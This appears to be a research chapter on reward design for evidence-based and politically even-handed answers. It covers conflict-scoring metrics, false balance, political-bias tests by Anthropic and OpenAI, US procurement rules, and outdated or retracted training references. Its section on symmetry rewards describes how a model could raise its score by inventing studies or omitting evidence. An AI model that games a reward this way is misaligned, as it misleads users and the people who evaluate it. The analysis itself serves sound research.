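
### Two answers about drinking

Under a reward for reporting the evidence, this answer to whether moderate drinking protects the heart should score well:

> Moderate drinking probably doesn't protect the heart. Older observational studies found lower cardiovascular risk among moderate drinkers, but those drinkers differed from non-drinkers in other ways. Genetic studies and newer analyses of individual participants found no clinically significant benefit. No large randomized trial has settled the question.

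This one should score badly:

> Studies show that moderate drinking protects the heart.

Some studies did report a benefit, so a verifier that looks for any support would accept the short answer. But that answer leaves out the newer research, and its unqualified wording implies high certainty. The longer answer gives a conclusion, the evidence on each side and the reason for remaining doubt. Whether "probably" is right depends on how much weight a reviewer gives the genetic studies. A reviewer who rated the evidence as low-certainty would want "may" instead, so someone has to grade the evidence before a verifier can check the wording.

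Suppose the source collection returns three older studies that found a benefit and two newer ones that did not. The longer answer contains five claims, and the sources conflict only on its conclusion, which two studies support and three contradict. The table compares this answer with the short answer and two others, assuming that the verifier treats "older studies found a lower risk" as a claim about those studies and not about alcohol.

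| Answer | CS-C | CS-R | CS-R if ten websites repeat an older study |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Studies show that moderate drinking protects the heart" | 1 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| "Moderate drinking doesn't protect the heart" | 1 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| The longer answer | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| "Some studies find a benefit and others don't" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ConflictScore correctly rates the longer answer above either flat one. But CS-R ranks the flat "yes" above the flat "no", even though "no" is closer to the current evidence, and both measures give the best score to a vague answer that draws no conclusion.

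### Counting documents is not weighing them

The flat "yes" does better only because the older studies outnumber the newer ones. CS-R counts a small observational study as heavily as a large trial. Copying makes this worse, because if ten news sites repeat one older study's finding, the verifier has thirteen supporting documents instead of three, although nobody has collected new data.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all documents equally, and one of their examples shows how this can lead to a wrong answer. According to TruthfulQA's reference answer, chewing gum is legal in Singapore, but importing and selling it are not. A model first answered correctly, then changed its answer after the feedback because several official-looking pages said chewing gum was illegal.

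Models may also count sources when they should weigh them. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews and asked for the reviewers' conclusions. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the reviewers' conclusion, but only 41% when none did. Telling the models to grade each study's design and evidence didn't remove the pattern.

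The comparison is slightly circular, since DeepSeek V3 also judged which studies agreed. Some of the questions were also legitimately hard, because several small trials can each be inconclusive and still show a clear effect when reviewers combine them. The right conclusion may therefore not appear in any single document, and neither ConflictScore measure allows for this.

### False balance

Rewarding a model for acknowledging disagreement may also teach it to report disagreement even where there is little. False balance means presenting a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as equally credible. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) traces it to journalists' wish to be fair, which works for opinions but misleads readers about facts.

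Suppose nine documents report that vaccines don't cause autism and a tenth says they do. CS-C counts the plain statement "vaccines don't cause autism" as a conflict, just as it would if the documents were split five to five. The statement's CS-R is only 0.10, but "some sources find a link and others don't" would score 0. Training a model to lower either score would therefore encourage it to make a settled question sound open. AVeriTeC's system overused its conflict label for a similar reason, and the mistakes on ConflictBench's contentious questions would add to the problem.

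Models may not already have this habit. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested whether three small open models retreated from the scientific consensus on climate change, vaccines and evolution when users expressed doubt. None drifted into false balance. On climate, one model roughly tripled its use of language affirming the consensus, although it became slightly weaker at rebutting vaccine myths. A badly designed reward could therefore introduce a fault that these models mostly lacked.

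Defenders can reply that the right response depends on the kind of conflict. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, divide sets of documents into five types: no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions or research results, outdated information, and misinformation. The model should give a balanced summary of conflicting research, firmly correct misinformation, and give the current answer when documents disagree only because some are old. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) proposes a similar policy of answering when sources agree, explaining any important disagreement, and abstaining when the evidence is insufficient.

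Training can teach part of this. Mishra and colleagues trained four models to imitate examples in which the writer assesses each document, names the type of conflict, and then answers or refuses. On a 0-to-1 measure of how well a model refuses when the documents can't support an answer, the original models scored at most 0.43 and the trained models at least 0.83. But that result concerns missing evidence, and misinformation made up only 2% of the training examples. The approach also depends on deciding whether a minority view is legitimate research or misinformation, which may itself be disputed.

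### Weighting sources by quality

A more direct remedy is to give better documents more weight. If document $d$ has weight $w_d$, the ratio for each claim becomes

$$\frac{\sum_{d \text{ contradicts}} w_d}{\sum_{d \text{ supports}} w_d + \sum_{d \text{ contradicts}} w_d}$$

In the drinking example, suppose each older study has a weight of 1 and each newer one a weight of 4. The flat "yes" now scores 0.73 and the flat "no" 0.27, which puts them in the right order. The longer answer's score improves to 0.05. A developer could also treat copies of the same study as one document, and give a page of vaccine myths a weight of 0 so it no longer creates a conflict.

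Weights don't fix the problem of the vague answer, which still scores 0, so the reward must also give credit for reaching the right conclusion. The scoring guide Gumus uses could serve as a model. An answer earns 3 points for the direction of the effect, 2 for a certainty level close to the review's, and 1 for suitable wording, and it loses 3 for overclaiming. "Some studies find a benefit and others don't" would earn little. The reference answer becomes a graded conclusion instead of "yes" or "no".

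Setting the weights requires rating each source, and automatic ratings are still crude. When Liu and colleagues had a model judge how trustworthy each document was before revising its answers, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 85.03% to 85.19%, or about one more right answer in 600. Mishra and colleagues derive their quality labels from each document's web address. An address may identify the publisher, but the same medical journal can publish both a weak observational study and a strong trial.

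Expert reviews offer better ratings, but only for questions that somebody has reviewed. A systematic review takes an average of 67 weeks, according to Polzak and colleagues, and its ratings may need to change when new trials appear or a journal retracts a paper. Reviews also overlap. If two draw on the same ten trials, counting them as independent would overstate the support for one side, much as counting copied news stories separately would.

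The choice of weights can also determine which answer earns the higher reward. If the three older studies have a weight of 1 each, the flat "yes" scores better if the two newer studies weigh less than 1.5 each, and the flat "no" scores better if they weigh more. Reasonable reviewers could disagree about the right weight, so whoever chooses the trusted sources and their weights partly chooses the model's conclusion.

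## Reward even-handedness on political questions

Choosing which sources to trust is hardest in politics, because many users will suspect whoever chooses them of favoring one side. Better sources would settle only the factual part of the argument over voter ID laws. On this view, a developer should reward a model for informing people about political questions without taking sides, so that supporters and opponents of these laws could both consider the answer fair.

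The companies that favor this approach mostly justify it by appealing to users' independence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that a model fails its users if it argues more persuasively for one side or refuses to engage with some arguments, because people should form their own judgments. Political pressure also matters. When Anthropic published its method in November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported the announcement in the context of the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI".

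### Training towards written traits

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes character training, a form of reinforcement learning that uses no reference answer. Anthropic writes down traits it wants the model to have and rewards responses more the closer they come to those traits. One trait is that the model tries to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Others are that it avoids strong partisan stances on complex issues where reasonable people disagree, discusses abortion or gun control without giving an opinion, and respects traditional values alongside progressive ones. Anthropic has trained models on such traits since early 2024. It regularly revises the traits and calls the process experimental.

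The company reinforces the training with a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. The company's list of desired behaviors includes factual accuracy, neutral wording and the ability to state each side's case in terms that side would recognize.

Rewarding a model for hiding its politics can conflict with rewarding it for accuracy, because a true answer can still suggest a political affiliation. The claim that human emissions are warming the planet is very well supported, but an American who hears a stranger make it may guess that the stranger votes Democratic. A model rewarded only for hiding its politics would therefore score higher by being vague about climate change. None of the seven traits that Anthropic published covers a case where the evidence favors one party's claim. The trait about partisan stances applies only to issues that the model believes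 are complex, so it depends on some prior way of telling complex issues from settled ones.

### Asking for both sides

Anthropic tests the result with a method it calls Paired Prompts. A model receives two requests on the same topic from opposing political positions, for example one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. The automated version has 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, funny stories and questions about what research supports a position. A second model then grades the responses on three measures:

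- **Even-handedness:** whether both requests got helpful responses with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether a response acknowledges the other side, for instance with a caveat or a counterargument.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declined to help.

Anthropic tested six models in 2025.

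| Model | Even-handedness | Responses acknowledging the other side | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | below 31% | below 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | below 31% | below 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic treats the top four models as about equal. The comparison with GPT-5 is imperfect, because the Claude models ran with a system prompt instructing them to be even-handed and GPT-5 ran with none. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the scores. But Gemini also ran without a system prompt and scored highest.

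Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded every model in the main analysis, including itself. To check for favoritism, Anthropic had other models regrade a sample. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet on 92% of the even-handedness judgments, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. This is good evidence that the grading is consistent but weaker evidence that it is right, since two models trained on much the same text could make the same mistakes.

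In an appendix, Anthropic traces the largest gap between the graders, over Llama 4, to different ideas of what counts as even-handed. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response only remarked that the issue was complex and that people disagree, or in which one side got a clearly more persuasive case. Claude failed both kinds of pair. A developer who used one of these graders to assign rewards would therefore train somewhat different behavior depending on which one it picked.

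Newer Claude models score about the same or higher. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In September 2026, Anthropic reported 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 improved by treating opposing sides more equally in requests for funny stories and for persuasion. That is reasonable to fix, but it has little to do with whether the model gets disputed facts right.

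Chatbots appeared much less even-handed in a different test. 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a Washington Post analysis of chatbot answers on about 29 sensitive issues. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on almost all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning views 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, and never gave only a right-leaning view.

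Closely related Claude models probably do so well on one test and so badly on the other because many paired prompts tell the model which side to argue. A model can write equally good essays for both parties and still lean left when the user hasn't picked a side. Some of the left-leaning answers may also have been what the evidence supports, and neither a count of leanings nor a score for symmetry can distinguish those answers from biased ones.

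### OpenAI's split between facts and values

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, addresses this problem more directly. Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), the model should answer factual questions using reliable sources and emphasize the position with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally give relevant context and take no stance. Fundamental human rights violations are an exception, so the model should state plainly that slavery is wrong. OpenAI also warns against "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists, and against avoiding a topic because it is controversial.

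When several views deserve consideration, the model should make the best case for each and give them space in proportion to their "acceptance and evidential support". These two standards can conflict. For example, half the public may accept a claim about voter turnout that few studies support, and the Model Spec doesn't specify how much space to give that claim.

Users and outside developers can override these defaults, for example by asking for an argument from one side. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that they must do so explicitly, because a model's factual stance shouldn't change with the tone of a conversation. OpenAI also promises not to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which are common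 in political questions.

Written rules don't guarantee that models will follow them. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of 16 models, used language models to judge how well each followed the published rules. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions.

OpenAI has its own test as well. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. The company wrote five versions of each topic, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. It looked for five faults:

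1. dismissing the user's view in political terms
2. amplifying the user's slant
3. stating political opinions as the model's own
4. covering one side where several legitimate views exist
5. refusing to engage without a valid reason

The worst-case bias scores for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions led to more biased answers than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses show political bias, although that figure is low partly because few conversations are about politics.

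This design has one advantage over Paired Prompts for factual disputes, because OpenAI's five versions of a question about voter ID should all get the same turnout figure, while Anthropic's two requests often call for different content. OpenAI requires this consistency, saying the model may match the user's tone but its "factual grounding must remain neutral". A grader could check that the five figures match without knowing the right one. But a model could give the same wrong figure five times, and factual error isn't one of the five faults OpenAI grades. OpenAI also left web search out of the test, so the scores don't cover how its models choose sources.

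xAI, the company behind Grok, has emphasized truth more than balance. Its founder, Elon Musk, has said he wants an AI that seeks the truth as far as possible. In principle, that would allow a one-sided answer whenever the evidence is one-sided. Grok 4 still scored 96% on Anthropic's test, so the two aims don't have to produce very different scores.

### When the customer is the government

The US government has made both aims a condition of its contracts. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, in July 2025. That December, White House budget director Russell Vought gave agencies instructions for carrying it out. His memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), sets out the order's two principles for language models.

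The first requirement is truth-seeking. Models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory". The second is ideological neutrality. Models must be nonpartisan, and developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A developer could therefore sell a model with a deliberate political slant only if it disclosed the slant.

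A vendor has to supply an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for them to report answers that break the principles, and a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores. When its planned use calls for more, an agency can also ask for information on training steps that affect accuracy, system prompts on handling contradictory information, changes made to satisfy foreign regulators, and the results of bias tests, such as tests that use paired prompts. Agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The rules don't bind national security systems, although the memo encourages agencies to apply them there. They lapse after two years unless the budget office extends them.

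Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. For example, the clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued in May, requires the contractor to test for systematic bias, using paired prompts where feasible, and to recheck compliance every year. If the department finds material bias, the contractor must fix it at no extra cost. Otherwise the department can withhold payment or terminate the contract.

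The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, met more resistance to its draft AI clause. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, called the clause hard to implement. The group argued that the standards were vague and that perfect accuracy is impossible because models produce probable answers, 商傳媒 reports. It wanted the clause to require only commercially reasonable efforts from vendors. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected to a revised draft, and some of their objections were to the "unbiased AI principles" themselves, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

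The GSA issued the clause around October 1, before any formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the clause incorporated some public comments and that officials could use it immediately. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gives October 19 as the effective date. Some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice, according to *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026). The Pentagon sent its own guidance to acquisition leaders later that month, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

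The Energy Department's clause is stricter than the order in one respect. The order forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments, while the clause forbids default answers that "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", whatever the developer intended. Read literally, the clause could prohibit a true answer. If a party claims that voter ID laws have no effect on turnout and good studies find that they do, an accurate answer disadvantages that party's viewpoint. The clause also requires factual, grounded answers, but neither it nor Vought's memo gives a rule for when the two requirements conflict.

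### Two equal answers can both be wrong

The trouble with symmetry as a reward is easiest to see with a simple formula. Suppose a grader scores the strength of the case in each of two opposing answers, $s_1$ and $s_2$, from 0 to 1, and the model earns

$$R = 1 - |s_1 - s_2|$$

Suppose the model is asked for research showing that voter ID laws lower turnout, and then for research showing that they don't. If the studies mostly point one way, honest answers might score 0.9 and 0.4, for a reward of 0.5. The model could raise the reward to 1 by inventing studies for the weaker side, so that both answers score 0.9, or by leaving good studies out of the stronger answer, so that both score 0.4. Two equally false answers would also earn 1. Training would therefore favor the invented or weakened answers over the honest ones, much as training on an outdated reference answer favored "China" over "India".

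Anthropic's grading is more sophisticated than this formula, and the company presents Paired Prompts as a test, not a training reward. But one of its grading criteria is similar "strength of evidence", and the test includes tasks that explicitly require research or an evaluation of the evidence. On those tasks, an honest model should sometimes give unequal answers. A company that chose between versions of a model by their even-handedness scores would also be selecting for symmetry, even if it never used the test in training.

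Symmetry has another weakness when the rule applies to whatever is politically disputed, because politicians can dispute almost anything. If a party began to deny a well-established finding, a model trained to stay neutral between the parties might stop stating it, even though the scientific evidence had not changed. The model would then be most cautious about the facts that politicians had tried hardest to discredit.

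### Splitting the voter ID question

A better reward would separate the factual parts of a political question from the parts that depend on values. A user might ask, "Do voter ID laws lower turnout, and are they fair?" Researchers can study whether total turnout fell, whether it fell more in some groups than in others, and how many fraudulent votes the laws stopped. For these factual parts, the reward should depend on whether the model correctly reports the direction, size and uncertainty of the findings, with better studies counting for more.

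The rest is a value judgment about how to weigh access to voting against fraud prevention, and whether a small burden is unfair if it falls mainly on one group, even when turnout hardly changes. On these questions, the reward should depend on whether the model describes each position in terms its supporters would accept and lets the user decide.

Suppose, for illustration, that the best studies find a strict law lowers turnout by about half a percentage point. Four answers would then compare as follows.

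| Answer | Hides the model's politics? | Reports the finding? | Leaves the value judgment to the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "These laws lower turnout and are unfair." | No | Direction only | No |
| "These laws don't affect turnout and are fair." | No | No, it is wrong | No |
| "Some people say these laws lower turnout and others disagree." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The best studies find a fall of about half a point. Whether that is worth it depends on how you weigh access against preventing fraud." | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes |

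A reward for hiding the model's politics favors the third answer, which tells the user almost nothing, while a reward that separates the factual part of the question from the rest favors the fourth. If the studies had found no fall, the factual part would have supported an argument Republicans make, and training a model to hide its politics would have encouraged the same vagueness.

The split is harder to apply than the table suggests. Even the fourth answer assumes that the law prevents some fraud, which is a separate factual question. Calling the fall "only" half a point would favor one side, and converting the same number into thousands of missing voters would favor the other. Some common terms, such as "voter suppression", combine a claim about effects with an accusation about motives, so a verifier can't score them as simply true or false.

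Values also affect how people want uncertain findings reported. If a study can't rule out a fall of one point, someone who cares most about access may want the model to report a possible harm, while someone who cares most about fraud may want it to report that no harm has been shown. The model can give both readers the estimate and its margin of error, but it still has to put one before the other.

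### What symmetry can catch

Rewarding even-handedness can expose faults that an accuracy check would miss, which is a better argument for it than claiming that symmetry measures truth. A model could write a rich essay for one party and a thin one for the other without a single false sentence. It could joke about one party's politicians and decline to joke about the other's. A verifier that checked claims one at a time would find nothing wrong, but a paired test, which compares the two responses, would show the difference. For jokes, stories and pure value questions, there may be no factual standard to use instead.

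They can also point out that the published rules include accuracy as well as symmetry. Anthropic lists accuracy as a goal, OpenAI tells its models to follow the strongest evidence on factual questions, and the executive order lists truth-seeking first. On this reading, neutrality applies only to questions the facts don't settle. That position is sensible, but it protects accuracy only if the reward gives priority to the facts, and the published tests mostly score balance.

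Trust also matters for a practical reason: an accurate answer does little good if half the audience dismisses it as propaganda. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly see a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the result. This suggests that some of the slant comes from wording and emphasis, which a developer can change without changing any facts. But perceived fairness would be a risky reward on its own, because a model could earn it by telling people what they already believe. Some researchers would instead look for answers that people on opposing sides approve of.

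A developer could combine the two aims by checking the facts first. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer reports the relevant findings correctly and 0 if it gets them wrong or leaves them out, and let $e$ be a score from 0 to 1 for even-handed treatment of the rest. The reward is then

$$R = c\,(1 + e)$$

The vague third answer in the table would earn 0 because it omits the turnout finding. An answer that gave the correct figure and then declared the law unfair would earn about 1, and one that gave the figure and left the judgment to the user could earn up to 2. An answer that invented studies for the weaker side would get a $c$ of 0, so inventing them would no longer raise the reward. For a pure value question, with no finding to report, the developer could set $c$ to 1 and score only the balance.

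This proposal is untested. Someone must still decide before training what the studies show about turnout, and both parties would have good reason to care who decides.

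## How fast reference answers and sources go out of date

Under any of these rewards, the verifier compares answers with reference material that ages. A developer who trains on fixed references assumes they expire slowly enough to ignore. Dating every answer requires regular rechecking, which is worthwhile only if answers expire fairly fast.

### How much of five old tests has expired

Jiang and colleagues, who found the outdated population answer in SelfAware, checked five widely used sets of factual questions for outdated answers. They used a language model to pick out the time-sensitive questions, meaning those whose answers can change. An automatic lookup then searched Wikipedia for each answer as of July 19, 2025, and searched the wider web if Wikipedia didn't cover the question. The researchers also put the questions to eight language models.

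They compare three answers to each question $i$: the stored answer $y_i$, the current answer $y_i^*$ from the lookup, and the model's answer $\hat{y}_i$. With $N$ time-sensitive questions, the drift score is the share whose stored answer differs from the current one:

$$\text{Drift} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[y_i \neq y_i^*]$$

The misleading rate is the share on which the model gave the current answer and the test marked it wrong:

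$$\text{Misleading rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i^* \text{ and } \hat{y}_i \neq y_i]$$

Suppose 30 of 100 time-sensitive questions have expired answers, and a model gives the current answer to 12 of those 30. The drift score is 30% and the misleading rate is 12%.

| Test | Release | Drift score | Misleading rate, lowest to highest model | Implied average life of an answer |
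|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% | 9–20% | 17 years |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% | 8–17% | 6 years |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% | 10–24% | 22 years |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% | 8–23% | 7 years |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% | 11–22% | 6 years |

The last column is a rough calculation from the drift scores, not a result of the study. It uses the earlier formula for random changes, $1 - e^{-\Delta/T}$, and assumes every answer was right when the test came out. That assumption fails for SelfAware, which reuses older questions, so its answers probably last longer than six years.

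A test's age is a poor guide to how much of it has expired. BoolQ and Natural Questions came out two months apart, yet their drift scores are 64% and 24%. All these figures cover only the time-sensitive questions, so the expired share of each full test is smaller.

The lookup makes mistakes too. Annotators reviewed 105 of its answers and found that 89.5% accurately reflected the evidence it had retrieved, though that evidence could itself have been old. If every wrong lookup disagreed with the stored answer, a test with no expired answers would still have a drift score of about 10%. Correcting for that would lower the score for Natural Questions from 24% to about 15%, and for SelfAware from 28% to about 20%.

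The lookup's answers differed from 64% of BoolQ's stored answers, which real changes in the world can't easily explain. The questions have yes-or-no answers, so even random guesses would differ from only about half. Some of the mismatches may come from the lookup returning a phrase where the test stored a "yes".

The misleading rates also call for some caution. The two models with the highest averages, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-14B, were also used in the lookup, GPT-4o mini to extract answers and Qwen2.5-14B to decide whether to keep searching. This weakens Jiang and colleagues' suggestion that newer models give more up-to-date answers. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o mini matched the lookup on nearly every question that counted as expired (24.06% out of 24.19%), which is suspiciously good for a model released a year earlier. The other models were mostly small, and none was a reasoning model.

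Even after these downward adjustments, probably at least one in seven of the time-sensitive answers in each set had expired, which is too many for a developer to ignore.

### What an expired answer does in training

An expired answer in a test produces a misleading score, but in training it changes the model. Gupta and Joshi give a formula for how a verifier's mistakes affect learning. Let $\rho^+$ be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and $\rho^-$ the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer then earns $1 - \rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. Training compares answers within a group, so what matters is the gap between them:

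$$J = (1 - \rho^-) - \rho^+ = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A perfect verifier has a $J$ of 1. One that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones has a $J$ of 0.7, so the model still learns in the right direction, but at roughly 70% of the speed. When $J$ is 0, the reward carries no information, and when $J$ is negative, the reward favors wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite code generation experiments that fit this pattern. Training was slower or ended at a lower score when $J$ was positive but below 1, the model learned nothing when $J$ was 0, and its performance collapsed when $J$ was negative.

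Now take the population question with "China" as the stored answer. The verifier rejects every "India", so $\rho^-$ is 1. If the model's only wrong answer is "China", the verifier accepts every wrong answer as well, so $\rho^+$ is also 1 and

$$J = 1 - 1 - 1 = -1$$

The outdated reference pushes the model away from the right answer as strongly as a correct reference would push it toward that answer. The push is somewhat weaker if the model also gives wrong answers that the verifier correctly rejects. If half of its wrong answers were "United States", for example, $J$ would be −0.5. $J$ can't rise above 0 while the verifier rejects every right answer.

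More training cancels random noise, but not the error from an expired reference. Suppose a verifier has the correct reference but flips 10% of its verdicts at random. "India" then gets an average reward of 0.9 and "China" gets 0.1, so over a thousand attempts the mistakes mostly average out and the model learns the right answer. If the reference has expired, all thousand attempts push the model towards "China".

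A developer who looks only at a verifier's overall accuracy can't distinguish expired references from random errors. If 5% of the references have expired and the rest are perfect, the average $J$ over the training set is at worst 0.9, the same as for a verifier that makes random errors 5% of the time in each direction. But random errors slightly slow the learning of every fact, while with expired references the model learns 95% of the facts at full speed and is trained away from the correct answer on the other 5%.

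In the earlier mathematics experiment, the reversed questions also had a $J$ of −1, but the correctly rewarded questions could offset them, which is unlikely with facts.

Expired answers may also teach a bias, because they consistently favour older facts, unlike random errors. A model trained on thousands of them might learn to prefer the older of two facts, even on questions outside the training set. No experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey tests this directly. The closest one used a model's own wrong answers as references, and the model's score on a standard mathematics test fell by 9 points when all the references were such answers. Expired answers resemble those references, because a model that learned from old text already leans towards the old answer.

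The harm from an expired reference depends on how confident the model is in the current answer. If the expired reference is "China" and a model answers "India" 99% of the time, 92% of its groups of eight contain only "India" and produce no update, because identical replies all get the same reward. In about 7%, a single "China" appears and gets an advantage of +2.65, while each "India" gets −0.38. If the model is split between the two answers, almost every group pushes it toward "China". Expired references therefore do the most damage to recent facts that a model has only partly learned.

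### Retracted and corrected sources

Verifiers that check long replies use documents, which also go out of date. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, so Jiang and colleagues could measure the effect of old text. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with current facts more often than with the stored answers, by 2.7 percentage points, but with the passages it agreed with the stored answers more often, by 12.2 points. A verifier is usually also a language model that reads passages, so pages saved before training, like those Binary RAR uses, could mislead it in the same way.

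Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched four public training datasets for errors that the documents' publishers had since corrected. In a collection of European Union law, 1,989 of 2,082 testable errors (95.5%) were still there. One French text required certain records to be kept for "at least one year", where the corrected version requires two. Of 100 random errors, 46 changed something serious, such as a figure, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule, though the count falls to 20 without the debatable cases about scope.

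The corrections are hard to find on the web. In a sample of English web pages, Gracia found 60 errors in Internet standards that sites were still copying after someone had reported them. The sample contained the corrected wording for only two of them. An AI model did nearly all the reading and classifying, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops related tools, so the exact counts deserve some caution.

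The one-year rule was a mistake from the day it appeared, so it isn't an expired claim. A validity interval for the directive wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the directive is still in force. The developer would need to record the correction itself.

Gracia estimates that peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training models, contains about 12,200 papers that journals later retracted. That is roughly a third of the retracted papers searched for, and the share was nearly half in health and biology. For 79% of the papers in a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

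A verifier also shouldn't treat every retracted finding as false, because a plagiarized result may well be correct. Of the retraction notices, 27% cite errors or unreliable results, 22% cite fake papers or manipulated peer review, 11% cite plagiarism and 10% cite duplicate publication.

Language models can't reliably identify retracted papers from memory. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 articles that journals had retracted before October 2023. The models' training data ran at least nine months past that date, and the articles had attracted unusual attention online, so this was close to a best case. GPT OSS 120B still classified 82% of them as unretracted, Gemma 3 84% and DeepSeek R1 88%. The models' responses often cited the lack of any sign of retraction in the text,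 which suggests that the models had only scanned the abstract.

False alarms were rare, about one in a thousand even when the models had the full text. But the models couldn't identify bad papers by close reading. When Thelwall asked them whether ordinary published articles contained clear errors in their methods, they flagged such errors in most of the articles.

CorVer and KLCF both use a frozen copy of Wikipedia as their source, and Wikipedia can cite papers that have been retracted. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) traced 1,181 citations of retracted papers in the English edition. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction and another 20.1% afterwards without a warning. These faulty citations lasted a median of 3.68 years, and longer when other scientists had cited the paper often, so a developer who downloaded a new copy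 of Wikipedia every year would still collect many of the same faulty citations.

Removing retracted claims from a model after training is also difficult. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) trained models to forget claims from 91 retracted papers, then asked about the same claims in new wordings. With one method, the share of questions on which OLMo-3-7B still reproduced the claim fell from 88% to 45% for the wordings used in training, but only from 85% to 78% for the new ones. Another method suppressed the claims in a Llama model under both sets of wordings, but also cut its score on a general knowledge test from 65% to 51%. Keeping retracted claims out of the source collection is probably easier than removing them from a model.

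### What live search fixes

A verifier with live search doesn't depend on an old copy, and test results from chatbots that use search show how well this works. In *Commercial AI chatbots are becoming news intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues tested six such chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. Each day, a program wrote multiple-choice questions from that day's stories in six regional BBC services, producing 2,100 questions in total. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, the oldest model, got 69.0%.

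Search accounted for much of this accuracy. When the researchers switched it off for four of the models on the American and Canadian questions, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 points. The models still scored between 51% and 61%, although the news was newer than their training data and guessing among five options would give 20%. They could evidently work out many answers from the wording. Asking questions without options lowered accuracy by 16 to 17 points, so 95% overstates how well these systems would verify open answers.

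Most of the remaining errors began with the search. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), an account by two of the researchers, divides the 1,497 wrong answers by cause, as judged by language models. In 38.8%, the search didn't find relevant enough material. In another 32.7%, it found a page on the same topic with different facts, and the model answered from that page.

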